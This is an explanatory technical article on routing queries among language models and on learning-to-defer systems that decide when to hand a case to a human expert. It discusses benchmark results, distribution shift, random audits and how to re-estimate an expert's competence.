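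The simplest routers use nearest neighbours. An embedding model converts each query into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. The router finds, say, the 100 benchmark queries nearest to the new one and averages each candidate model's scores on them. Other routers sort the benchmark queries into clusters in advance and use each cluster's averages. Both methods assume that the same models do well on queries with similar meanings, which is a form of the smoothness assumption. Every query has a nearest neighbour, however far away, so the router always produces an estimate.

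Learned predictors use a query's features to estimate each candidate model's chance of answering correctly. The features can be an embedding or something more readable. *SeLMRoute* (Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis, 2026) describes each query by 16 properties, such as how many reasoning steps it needs and how many constraints the answer must meet, and uses them to predict the scores of 20 models. These predictions depend on the relation between features and correctness still holding outside the benchmarks.

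A third approach uses internal activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes a query. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) run the query through an open model and record its activations before it writes anything. A small network uses these activations to estimate each candidate model's probability of success. The open model need not be one of the candidates, so the method also works for closed models, whose activations only the vendor can read. The method assumes that the activations that accompany hard benchmark questions also accompany hard questions elsewhere. Varshney and colleagues stress that they found a correlation, not a mechanism.

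### Why the baseline is the best single model

A company that distrusts its router can send every query to the model with the highest average score. A router that does worse than using that model alone is adding errors, even if it beats other routers or a random choice of model.

For a fair comparison, the company has to pick the single model using the training data, because picking it using the test results would rely on hindsight. It should pick the most accurate model, which may not be the largest or the most expensive.

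Cost makes the comparison harder to interpret. Many studies score a router by its utility, which is accuracy minus a penalty λ times the cost. Suppose a strong model is right on 80% of queries at 1 cent each, and a cheap one is right on 70% at 0.1 cents. A router that chooses between them by coin toss is right on 75% at an average of 0.55 cents. It costs 45% less than the strong model without using any information about the queries. If λ is 15 percentage points of accuracy for each cent, this router has a utility of 66.75, which is higher than the strong model's 65 but lower than the cheap model's 68.5. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) therefore choose the best single model separately for each value of λ.

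Real routers can save a lot of money but lose accuracy, even on familiar queries. Varshney and colleagues tested several on a pool of nine models, ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to much smaller open ones. One router based on embeddings saved 64% and another saved 57%, but they were 5.9 and 2.9 points less accurate than the best single model. The researchers' own router saved 29% and was 1.2 points more accurate than that model. These savings are relative to the most expensive model in the pool, so they would be smaller relative to the most accurate one if that one is cheaper. A company may well accept a few more errors for a much lower bill, but it needs to know both the savings and the change in accuracy to decide.

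### Results on unfamiliar queries

Varshney and colleagues also tested their router under two distribution shifts. In the first, they trained it on 4,722 science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and tested it on 3,503 humanities and social science questions. In the second, they removed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard research-level questions, from the training data and tested the router on 1,225 of its questions. The table gives each router's accuracy and, in brackets, the change in points from a version trained on all the benchmarks.

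| Router | Science to humanities | Hard benchmark removed |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 88.15% (−0.74) | 32.90% (−11.43) |
| One network on embeddings | 87.24% (−1.26) | 30.86% (−12.08) |
| Separate network for each model | 86.53% (−0.40) | 12.82% (−26.20) |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.36% (−0.43) | 23.43% (−6.37) |
| Graph network | 85.61% (−5.68) | 32.90% (−17.06) |

A router can lose little accuracy and still perform poorly. Nearest neighbours lost the least on the hard benchmark but finished nearly 10 points behind the activation router. The losses may also be overstated, because the versions trained on everything seem to have trained on some of the test questions. Varshney and colleagues set aside 15% of their 14,469 questions for testing, or about 2,170, yet the humanities test alone used 3,503. More seriously, neither test includes the best single model, so it is hard to judge whether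 an accuracy of 32.90% on very hard questions is good.

Xue and colleagues used a similar shift, training their router on the science questions in MMLU-Pro and testing it on the others. The router chooses both a model and a limit on the length of the answer. It matched the best model's accuracy at about 26% of the cost, while the next-best router needed 56%. However, the 26% figure is for the cheapest setting that matched the best model on the test queries, and a company would have to find that setting in advance. Some of the saving may also come from shorter answers rather than better choices of model. Comparing the router with one good model under a fixed length limit would separate the two effects.

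In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained routers on five tasks and tested them on three others: writing short programs (MBPP), choosing the ending of a passage (HellaSwag) and answering questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). Two established routers, RouterDC and GraphRouter, learned from every candidate model's score on every training query. The new router, BaRP, chose one model per query and learned only from that model's score and cost, as it would in use.

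| | MBPP | HellaSwag | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 68.24% | 83.72% | 46.29% | 66.08% |
| Always the largest model | 68.62% | 83.96% | 40.93% | 64.50% |
| GraphRouter | 64.29% | 70.87% | 22.20% | 52.45% |
| RouterDC | 39.06% | 69.60% | 25.00% | 44.55% |
| Always the smallest model | 34.43% | 25.48% | 27.49% | 29.14% |

The two established routers did far worse than the largest model on average, and on HotpotQA they did worse than even the smallest. BaRP's lead of 1.58 points comes entirely from HotpotQA. On the other two tasks, GPT-4 was both the largest and the most accurate model, and BaRP scored slightly lower. BaRP probably sent almost all the HellaSwag queries to GPT-4, since the next-best candidate was right on only 74.26% of them.

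The HotpotQA test used a different pool of six open models, and the largest may not have been the best. On Natural Questions, a training task with the same six models, BaRP scored 43.01% and the largest model scored 29.15%, a gap big enough to suggest that one of the smaller models was better overall. So although BaRP beat always using the largest model, it may not have beaten always using the best one.

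Perifanis and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, although they don't draw it themselves. Their router was right on 72.64% of familiar queries from 15 datasets, compared with 69.23% for the best single model. They then left out one dataset at a time, or a whole subject such as mathematics, and tested the router on what they had left out. Its accuracy fell to 67.02% for new datasets and 65.66% for new subjects. Replacing its 16 properties with embeddings, word counts or other descriptions gave between 65.4% and 67.3%. Every version was less accurate than the single model. That model had a slight advantage because it was chosen using all 15 datasets, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

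They also tried rejecting queries whose descriptions were uncertain, using a threshold set on familiar subjects. On new subjects, this removed about 3% of queries and raised accuracy from 65.32% to 65.38%. The router can confidently describe a query, for instance as a long algebra problem, even when it has no scores showing which models are good at algebra.

### Why similar queries mislead

In October 2026, Torti and colleagues reported tests of routers on RouterBench and SPROUT, two collections that together contain about 79,000 queries from 13 benchmarks. They left out each benchmark in turn and trained the routers on the rest of its collection. When they ignored cost, no router beat the best single model. The candidate models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact scores are a poor guide to current models, but the explanation doesn't depend on which models the routers choose from.

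On familiar queries, more than 95% of a query's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own benchmark, so the router is in effect looking up which model did best on that benchmark. Perifanis and colleagues' results fit this account. In repeated tests on familiar data, their router beat the best single model by 3.27 points, and a version given only each query's broad subject beat the same model by 2.27 points.

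When the query's own benchmark is missing, most of its neighbours come from a single other benchmark, which supplies 78% of them on average in RouterBench and 84% in SPROUT. Torti and colleagues predicted the candidate models' performance from each remaining benchmark separately. The benchmark that best predicted the differences between models was rarely the one that supplied the most neighbours. For example, the neighbours of a chemistry problem that requires a long calculation might be multiple-choice questions about chemical facts, although a mathematics benchmark would better predict which model can solve it.

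If cost is ignored, a router can improve on the best model only on queries that the best model gets wrong and a model that is weaker overall gets right. Torti and colleagues point out that some of these cases may be luck, because language models can give different answers to the same query and the collections record only one answer from each model. Suppose one model has an 80% chance of answering any query correctly and another has a 70% chance, independently. In a single run, the first fails and the second succeeds on 14% of queries. Someone who chose between the models after seeing which answers were correct would be right 94% of the time, but no router could exceed 80%.

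The same problem affects a common way of reporting results. On one pool of familiar queries, Varshney and colleagues' router closed 45.6% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice of model for each query. If part of that gap is luck, no router could close it completely. Recording several answers per query would show how much of the gap is luck.

A router's estimation errors do more harm when it has many models to choose from. Suppose the best model is right on 75% of unfamiliar queries and ten others are right on 70%. If the router picks the model with the highest estimated accuracy, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it will pick a weaker model on about two queries in three and be right on less than 72% overall. Always using the model with the best overall average avoids this loss because that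 average comes from thousands of queries. For the same reason, an expert's overall average can be a better guide than a short local record.

### Routers built to transfer

Torti and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the embeddings with activations from one layer of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They also replaced nearest neighbours with benchmark averages. A classifier estimates how much a query resembles each training benchmark, and the router uses these estimates to weight each candidate model's average scores and costs on those benchmarks. The table shows utility on benchmarks left out of training, averaged over 13 values of λ.

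| | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours, embeddings | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Nearest neighbours, activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Benchmark averages, embeddings | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Benchmark averages, activations | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

Both remedies helped, and they worked best together. They also beat Varshney and colleagues' more complex network on RouterBench when the two approaches used the same open model, though that network scored higher on SPROUT, at 0.7829.

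Activations improve on embeddings partly because they find neighbours with the same answer format as the query. Among neighbours found with activations, 99.9% in RouterBench and 90% in SPROUT matched the query on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended, compared with 76% and 59% of those found with embeddings. Requiring embedding neighbours to have the same format recovered about nine tenths of the gain on RouterBench but only about a quarter on SPROUT, so activations must carry other useful information that nobody has yet identified.

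Much of the gain on RouterBench came from predicting cost. Using activations only to estimate cost raised the utility of nearest neighbours from 0.6615 to 0.6965, while using them only to estimate accuracy raised it to 0.6754. On SPROUT, the accuracy estimates mattered more, but even there none of these routers beat the best single model when cost was ignored. They can help a company spend less, but on this evidence they won't give it more correct answers on a new kind of query.

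Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, give the router each candidate model's results on a handful of queries from the new setting and keep its weights fixed. They trained it on 1.73 million results from four collections, hiding the models' names and constantly changing the pool of candidates and the task. The router therefore had to learn to infer a model's strengths from its record, rather than memorise which model was good at what.

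They tested it on MMR-Bench, a benchmark with images as well as text, which they had left out of training. The last column of the table shows a baseline called Context-Mean, which appears to choose the model with the best average on the supplied examples.

| Examples per candidate | Pretrained router | Best other method | Context-Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.23 | 71.00 | 70.67 |
| 16 | 74.57 | 73.38 | 73.11 |
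| 32 | 74.87 | 74.33 | 74.33 |
| 64 | 75.04 | 74.40 | 74.40 |
| 40% of the data | 76.14 | 76.07 | 75.76 |

This is the most encouraging recent result, because the router stays ahead of what seems to be the best-single-model baseline on a benchmark it never trained on, and the scores measure only quality. But its lead over the best other method shrinks from 2.23 points with eight examples to 0.07 with many. At 32 and 64 examples, no other method beat Context-Mean. Two of the learned routers had identical scores to Context-Mean in every column, which suggests that they sent every query to the same model.

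Eight more examples per candidate helped about as much as pretraining did. With 16 examples, Context-Mean almost matched the pretrained router's score with eight, and the best other method exceeded it. When Lai and Ye added a new model to the pool, the pretrained router needed 16 scored examples of that model's work before the larger pool outperformed the original one. A company that can score its own queries cheaply may therefore gain more from scoring more of them than from using a more sophisticated router.

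## Re-estimating competence after deployment

A company can test every model in its pool on the same thousand questions overnight, but a hospital can't do that with a radiologist. Once a deferral system is in use, the hospital learns about her competence mainly from the scans the system sends her, and which scans it sends depends on its existing estimate of her competence.

In the first hospital example, the radiologist is right on 96% of adult scans and the model on 88%. Suppose the hospital receives 200 adult scans a day and estimates her accuracy from her latest answers. She returns to work too soon after an illness, her accuracy on adult scans falls to 80%, and the rule rightly gives those scans to the model. Two weeks later she is back at 96%. But the system no longer sends her adult scans, so its estimate stays at 80%, and the hospital makes 16 avoidable errors a day until the estimate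 is corrected.

When a system overestimates an expert's competence, it keeps sending her scans, and her mistakes bring the estimate down. But if the estimate is too low, the system can stop sending her scans and so lose the evidence that would correct it. A system that learns only from deferred cases will therefore tend to defer too little over time. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own system and suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

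### What the hospital finds out, and when

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of feedback. With full information, the system learns how every choice would have turned out. With bandit feedback (named after slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine she plays), it learns only how the choice it made turned out. Most hospitals fall in between, because they can score the model on every scan but the radiologist only on the scans she read.

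The correct diagnosis may arrive late. In the queue that Saketos and colleagues study, the label for a deferred question becomes available only after the expert reaches it, so a surge of unfamiliar cases slows learning about those cases. A diagnosis that depends on follow-up can take months, and by then it measures how accurate the radiologist was when she read the scan, which may differ from how accurate she is now.

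Some errors also take longer to surface than others. A biopsy may expose a false alarm within weeks, while a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the next screening. If the hospital counts every answer not yet shown to be wrong as right, the radiologist's recent record will look too good, especially for finding disease. The hospital can leave out recent scans until both kinds of error have had time to surface, or ask a panel of senior radiologists to label a sample straight away.

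### Random audits

The remedy is to send the expert a small random share of the cases the rule would have kept and find out the correct answer for each. If the hospital audits 5% of its adult scans, the radiologist reads ten a day. Eight days after she recovers, she will have read about 77 of her last 80 audited scans correctly. The 95% interval for her accuracy runs from about 89% to 99%, above the model's 88%, so the hospital can start deferring adult scans to her again. By then it will have made roughly 125 avoidable errors, and auditing 10% of the scans instead would halve the wait.

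While her accuracy is still 80%, letting her decide ten scans a day instead of the model adds about one error a day. The hospital can avoid most of these extra errors by having both her and the model read the scans and a colleague settle disagreements. Audited scans should look the same to her as other deferred scans, because people may decide differently when they know a model has deferred to them.

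The number of audited cases the hospital needs depends on the expert's accuracy p and the margin of error d it can accept. At 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

If accuracy is near 70%, it takes about 323 labelled cases to estimate it to within 5 points, and about 81 to estimate it to within 10. If accuracy is near 95%, 73 cases are enough to estimate it to within 5 points. The total number of scans the hospital handles makes little difference to these figures.

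These numbers apply to each kind of case separately. If the hospital draws 323 scans from all its patients and 5% of them are newborns, only about 16 scans will show newborns, and the margin of error for that group will be about 22 points. The overall average could stay the same while she improves on adults and gets worse on children. Estimating her accuracy to within 5 points on each of four kinds of scan takes about 1,300 labelled cases.

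Rare kinds of scan need a higher audit share. If the model keeps 4,000 scans of one kind each month, auditing 2% of them yields 80, but if it keeps only 160 of another kind, the hospital has to audit half to get as many. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) goes further when gathering training data, choosing for each case which expert to ask and with what probability. Its method makes at most one query per case and achieves accuracy comparable to training on every expert's answers.

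When the shares differ, the hospital has to weight the results. Suppose the radiologist read 1,000 deferred scans and got 960 right. The model kept another 4,000, and the hospital had her read 80 of them (2%) as an audit. She got 60 of those right. Pooling her answers gives an accuracy of 94%. But each audited scan represents 50 of the scans the model kept, so her estimated accuracy over all 5,000 scans is about 79%.

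Audits are also too slow to follow rapid changes. Auditing 323 cases at ten a day takes more than a month, so the hospital can know her accuracy to within 5 points only if her accuracy stays fairly stable for that long. If she gets worse late every morning, the audits will show only her daily average unless the hospital groups them by hour, and collecting enough cases for each hour would take even longer.

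### Following the expert's recent record

To deal with faster changes, Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that uses the expert's latest results. The best rule is the same as before, except that the expert's competence depends on the time as well as the case.

The system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier cases. For each new case, the network receives a description of the image and whether the expert's last known answer was right. It then updates the summary and computes a score for deferring, and the system defers if no diagnosis scores higher. During training, the network receives whether the expert was right on every case, but after deployment it receives this only for deferred cases and reuses the last result until a new one arrives.

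Mou and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10. They picked three of the 18 crowd workers whose accuracy had fallen sharply within a session and simulated an expert with each worker's accuracy curve. The table shows the whole system's accuracy over sessions of 50 images.

| | Worker who collapses late | Worker with a brief lapse | Worker who declines, then partly recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind rule | 90.38% | 91.51% | 93.93% |
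| Recurrent rule | 93.70% | 93.66% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent rule, feedback every ten images | 93.49% | 93.64% | 94.84% |
| Recurrent rule, no feedback | 93.34% | 93.62% | 94.80% |

The recurrent rule gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points over the time-blind one. Withholding all feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all of it came from what the network had learned in training about when each worker tends to falter. A simpler version, which ignores the expert's results and learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session, did about as well. A rule based only on timing can account for a radiologist who tires at the same time every day, but it can't adjust to a week of illness.

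Feedback matters more when the expert departs from the pattern seen in training. When Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by another 15 points for five images in a row, feedback improved results by 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers. Even with feedback, the recurrent rule's lead over the time-blind rule shrank to 2.43, 0.74 and 0.15 points. When they extended the sessions by ten images, the recurrent rule sometimes did worse than the time-blind one, by up to 1.58 points.

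Delayed feedback seems to do more harm than wrong or missing feedback. For the worker whose competence collapses late, the benefit of immediate feedback was 0.36 points. This fell to 0.27 when 30% of the results were wrong, to 0.25 when only a quarter of them arrived, and to 0.15 when they arrived only every ten images. These differences are within the margin of error, but they make sense because old results reflect the expert's past competence. If a hospital has to choose, it should probably label a few audited scans promptly rather than all of them months later.

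Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' real answers. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. But the curves used in training came from the same 200 answers per worker, so the system had already learned when the lapses would occur.

On chest X-rays, the recurrent rule raised the average AUROC over 14 findings from 0.792 to 0.836. With a drift pattern taken from an emergency department, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.806. The expert was a simulated radiologist whose fatigue Mou and colleagues had exaggerated, so the gain with a real radiologist could be much smaller.

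Apart from the replayed answers, all the experts were simulated, and their accuracy varied over time but not from case to case. The mix of cases also stayed the same. The experiments therefore test competence shift without covariate shift, but a new hospital may face both. A radiologist there could give a run of wrong answers because she is tired or because her scans are harder. A rule trained on experts who are equally good at every case can't have learned to tell these causes apart, and might stop sending her adult scans because she misread several scans of newborns.

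### Learning from each case as it comes

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the deferral rule keep learning after deployment as the available experts change. In each round, the system receives a case and a list of available experts. It either answers or picks an expert, then learns only whether the answer was right and, if it picked an expert, the cost of consulting them. When the system itself answers wrongly, it doesn't learn the correct answer unless only two answers were possible.

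The system usually takes the option with the highest score, but in round t, with probability γ_t, it chooses at random among all possible answers and available experts. When it updates the scores, it divides each result by the probability of the choice that produced it, just as the hospital weights its audited scans. In the main theorem, γ_t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half, so the probability of a random choice is 10% at the thousandth case and 1% at the millionth.

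A hospital shouldn't copy this method exactly, because it chooses at random among diagnoses as well as radiologists. With ten possible diagnoses and three radiologists, about three quarters of the random choices would give the patient a random diagnosis. If the hospital learns the correct diagnosis afterwards, it needs to randomise only who reads the scan.

Dang and colleagues measure success by regret, the system's total loss over T cases minus the loss of the best single rule chosen in hindsight. They prove that:

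expected regret = O((B · N^(3/2) · ρ + 1) · T^(2/3))

N is the number of possible answers plus the number of experts, B limits the size of the rule's weights, and ρ limits the size of the inputs. Regret grows more slowly than the number of cases, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. If one option is almost always clearly the best, regret grows only with the square root of the number of cases, and halving the bound takes four times as many.

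The proof allows experts to change over time, but it assumes that a single linear rule can be the best possible in every round, as measured by the loss used in training. The inputs must therefore include something that tracks the change, such as the date or the time of day. If a radiologist's eyesight deteriorates and nothing in the inputs reflects it, the guarantee doesn't apply. Because the share of random choices shrinks over time, the system would also detect a late recovery much more slowly than an early one. A constant audit share requires more random choices in the long run but detects late changes as quickly as early ones.

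In one experiment, three simulated experts gradually swapped specialities over 100,000 news stories, and the new method kept sending stories to experts who were accurate on them. Another experiment used CIFAR-10 images with added noise and three experts built from people's labels, each made reliable on only four of the ten categories. The new method was right on 65.2% of images, compared with 61.5% for a system that used the model's answer when the model was at least 50% confident and otherwise picked an expert at random.

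The test on noisy images provides little evidence about how experts handle unfamiliar cases. People had labelled the clean photographs, so the noise affected only the model, and the experts' competence stayed fixed. The new method also learned which expert to ask but not when to rely on the model. It sent about 95% of images to experts, who were right on 68% of them. The comparison system left about 45% of images to the model, and its overall accuracy implies that the model was right on roughly 88% of those. A system that kept the same confident model answers and chose experts as well as the new method did could have reached about 77% accuracy, if the experts did equally well on the remaining images.

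### Experts the system has never seen

A radiologist covering a colleague's leave may have no record at the hospital. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, have each new expert first answer a small set of cases with known answers, called a context set. A network encodes each case together with its correct answer and the expert's answer, then averages the results into a description of the expert. The deferral rule uses this description alongside the new case. Another version gives more weight to context cases that resemble the new one, so an expert who is poor overall can still receive the cases they handle well.

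Tailor and colleagues trained the system on ten simulated experts, then replaced five of them for the test. The context sets contained 50 cases for traffic signs and CIFAR-10, and 140 for skin lesions. The system beat a rule built for the average expert, and its advantage was largest when the experts' strengths differed most.

Fifty cases spread over ten categories give only about five per category, and an expert who gets all five right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 100%. Fifty cases were enough in the simulation because each expert was perfect on one category and uniformly reliable across the other nine, so a few answers could identify the expert's type. Real radiologists may not fall into such clear types.

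Without a context set, the system left nearly 99% of cases to the model. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, which holds only if the model can handle the cases. If the scans are unfamiliar to the model, the system could keep them from a new expert who reads them well.

Training such a system can also require many answers from many experts. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) deals with experts who have each labelled only a small part of the data. It uses one model for all the experts, conditioned on a few of each expert's answers, instead of training a separate model for each.

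Tailor and colleagues assume that new experts come from the same population as those in training. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* attributes failures outside that population to the way earlier systems represent skill, with a fixed position for each category. Suppose none of the experts in training was good at melanoma. Training would not have taught the deferral rule to defer when the value in the melanoma position was high, so the rule may fail to defer melanoma cases to a new expert who excels at them. The paper proposes giving the rule only relative information, such as the model's confidence in its top diagnosis and the expert's estimated skill at that same diagnosis, so that what it learns from one disease carries over to others.

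An earlier version of that work, *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, estimates a new expert's accuracy on each category from a few of their answers, without needing any expert's answers on the training images. On experts unlike those in training, it improved on the next-best method by up to 28% in relative terms. But an estimate for each diagnosis can still be wrong for new patients. For example, a radiologist who recognised pneumonia in the adults in her context set may miss it in newborns.

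*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids training a deferral rule. It uses conformal prediction to list the plausible labels for a case. If there is only one, the model answers. Otherwise, the case goes to the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. The method used 140 answers per expert to assess skill on skin lesions and 800 on CIFAR-10, plus 700 in each case to tune the system. The trained methods it was compared with used 8,000 and 50,000 answers per expert, respectively. To add an expert, the hospital only has to supply a set of that expert's answers.

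The method can overstate an expert's skill because it counts only past cases where both the correct label and the expert's answer are on the list. Suppose a radiologist has read 40 scans that showed either disease A or disease B. She wrongly answered C on 20 of them and got 18 of the other 20 right. Her score for telling A from B is 90%, although she was right on only 45% of the scans. The method also assumes that the cases used to assess experts resemble the new ones, and leaves changes in an expert's performance to future work.

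### When to pause deferral or refit the rule

A hospital that checks its estimates often will see many false alarms. If it tests ten kinds of case every week for a change from the old estimate, at 95% confidence, chance alone will produce about 26 alarms a year. Confirming each one on a fresh sample reduces that to about one. With that safeguard, these events should trigger action:

- **The expert is now worse than the model on some kind of case.** Pause deferral for that kind once the 95% interval for the difference between them lies entirely on the model's side. Both have answered the deferred and audited cases, so the hospital can compare them directly. Keep the audits running, or nobody will know when to resume.
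- **Audits show that the expert is better on cases the model keeps.** Refit the rule, using the audited cases with their proper weights. Audited cases also serve as new known cases, each with its own certified radius.
- **The deferral rate changes although the threshold hasn't.** Check whether the mix of cases has changed, and raise the audit share until there are enough labels to tell whether the rule still works.
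- **A new kind of case appears.** Treat the competence of both the expert and the model as unknown until each has answered about 80 labelled cases of that kind.
- **The expert, the model, the scanner or the deferral message changes.** Collect new answers under the new conditions before relying on the old estimate.
- **Labels stop arriving on time.** If the latest labelled cases are older than the period over which the expert's accuracy could change, have a panel label some recent ones.
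- **Neither the expert nor the model is accurate enough.** Stop automatic decisions on that kind of case and find another expert, since refitting the rule can only choose between two inadequate answers.
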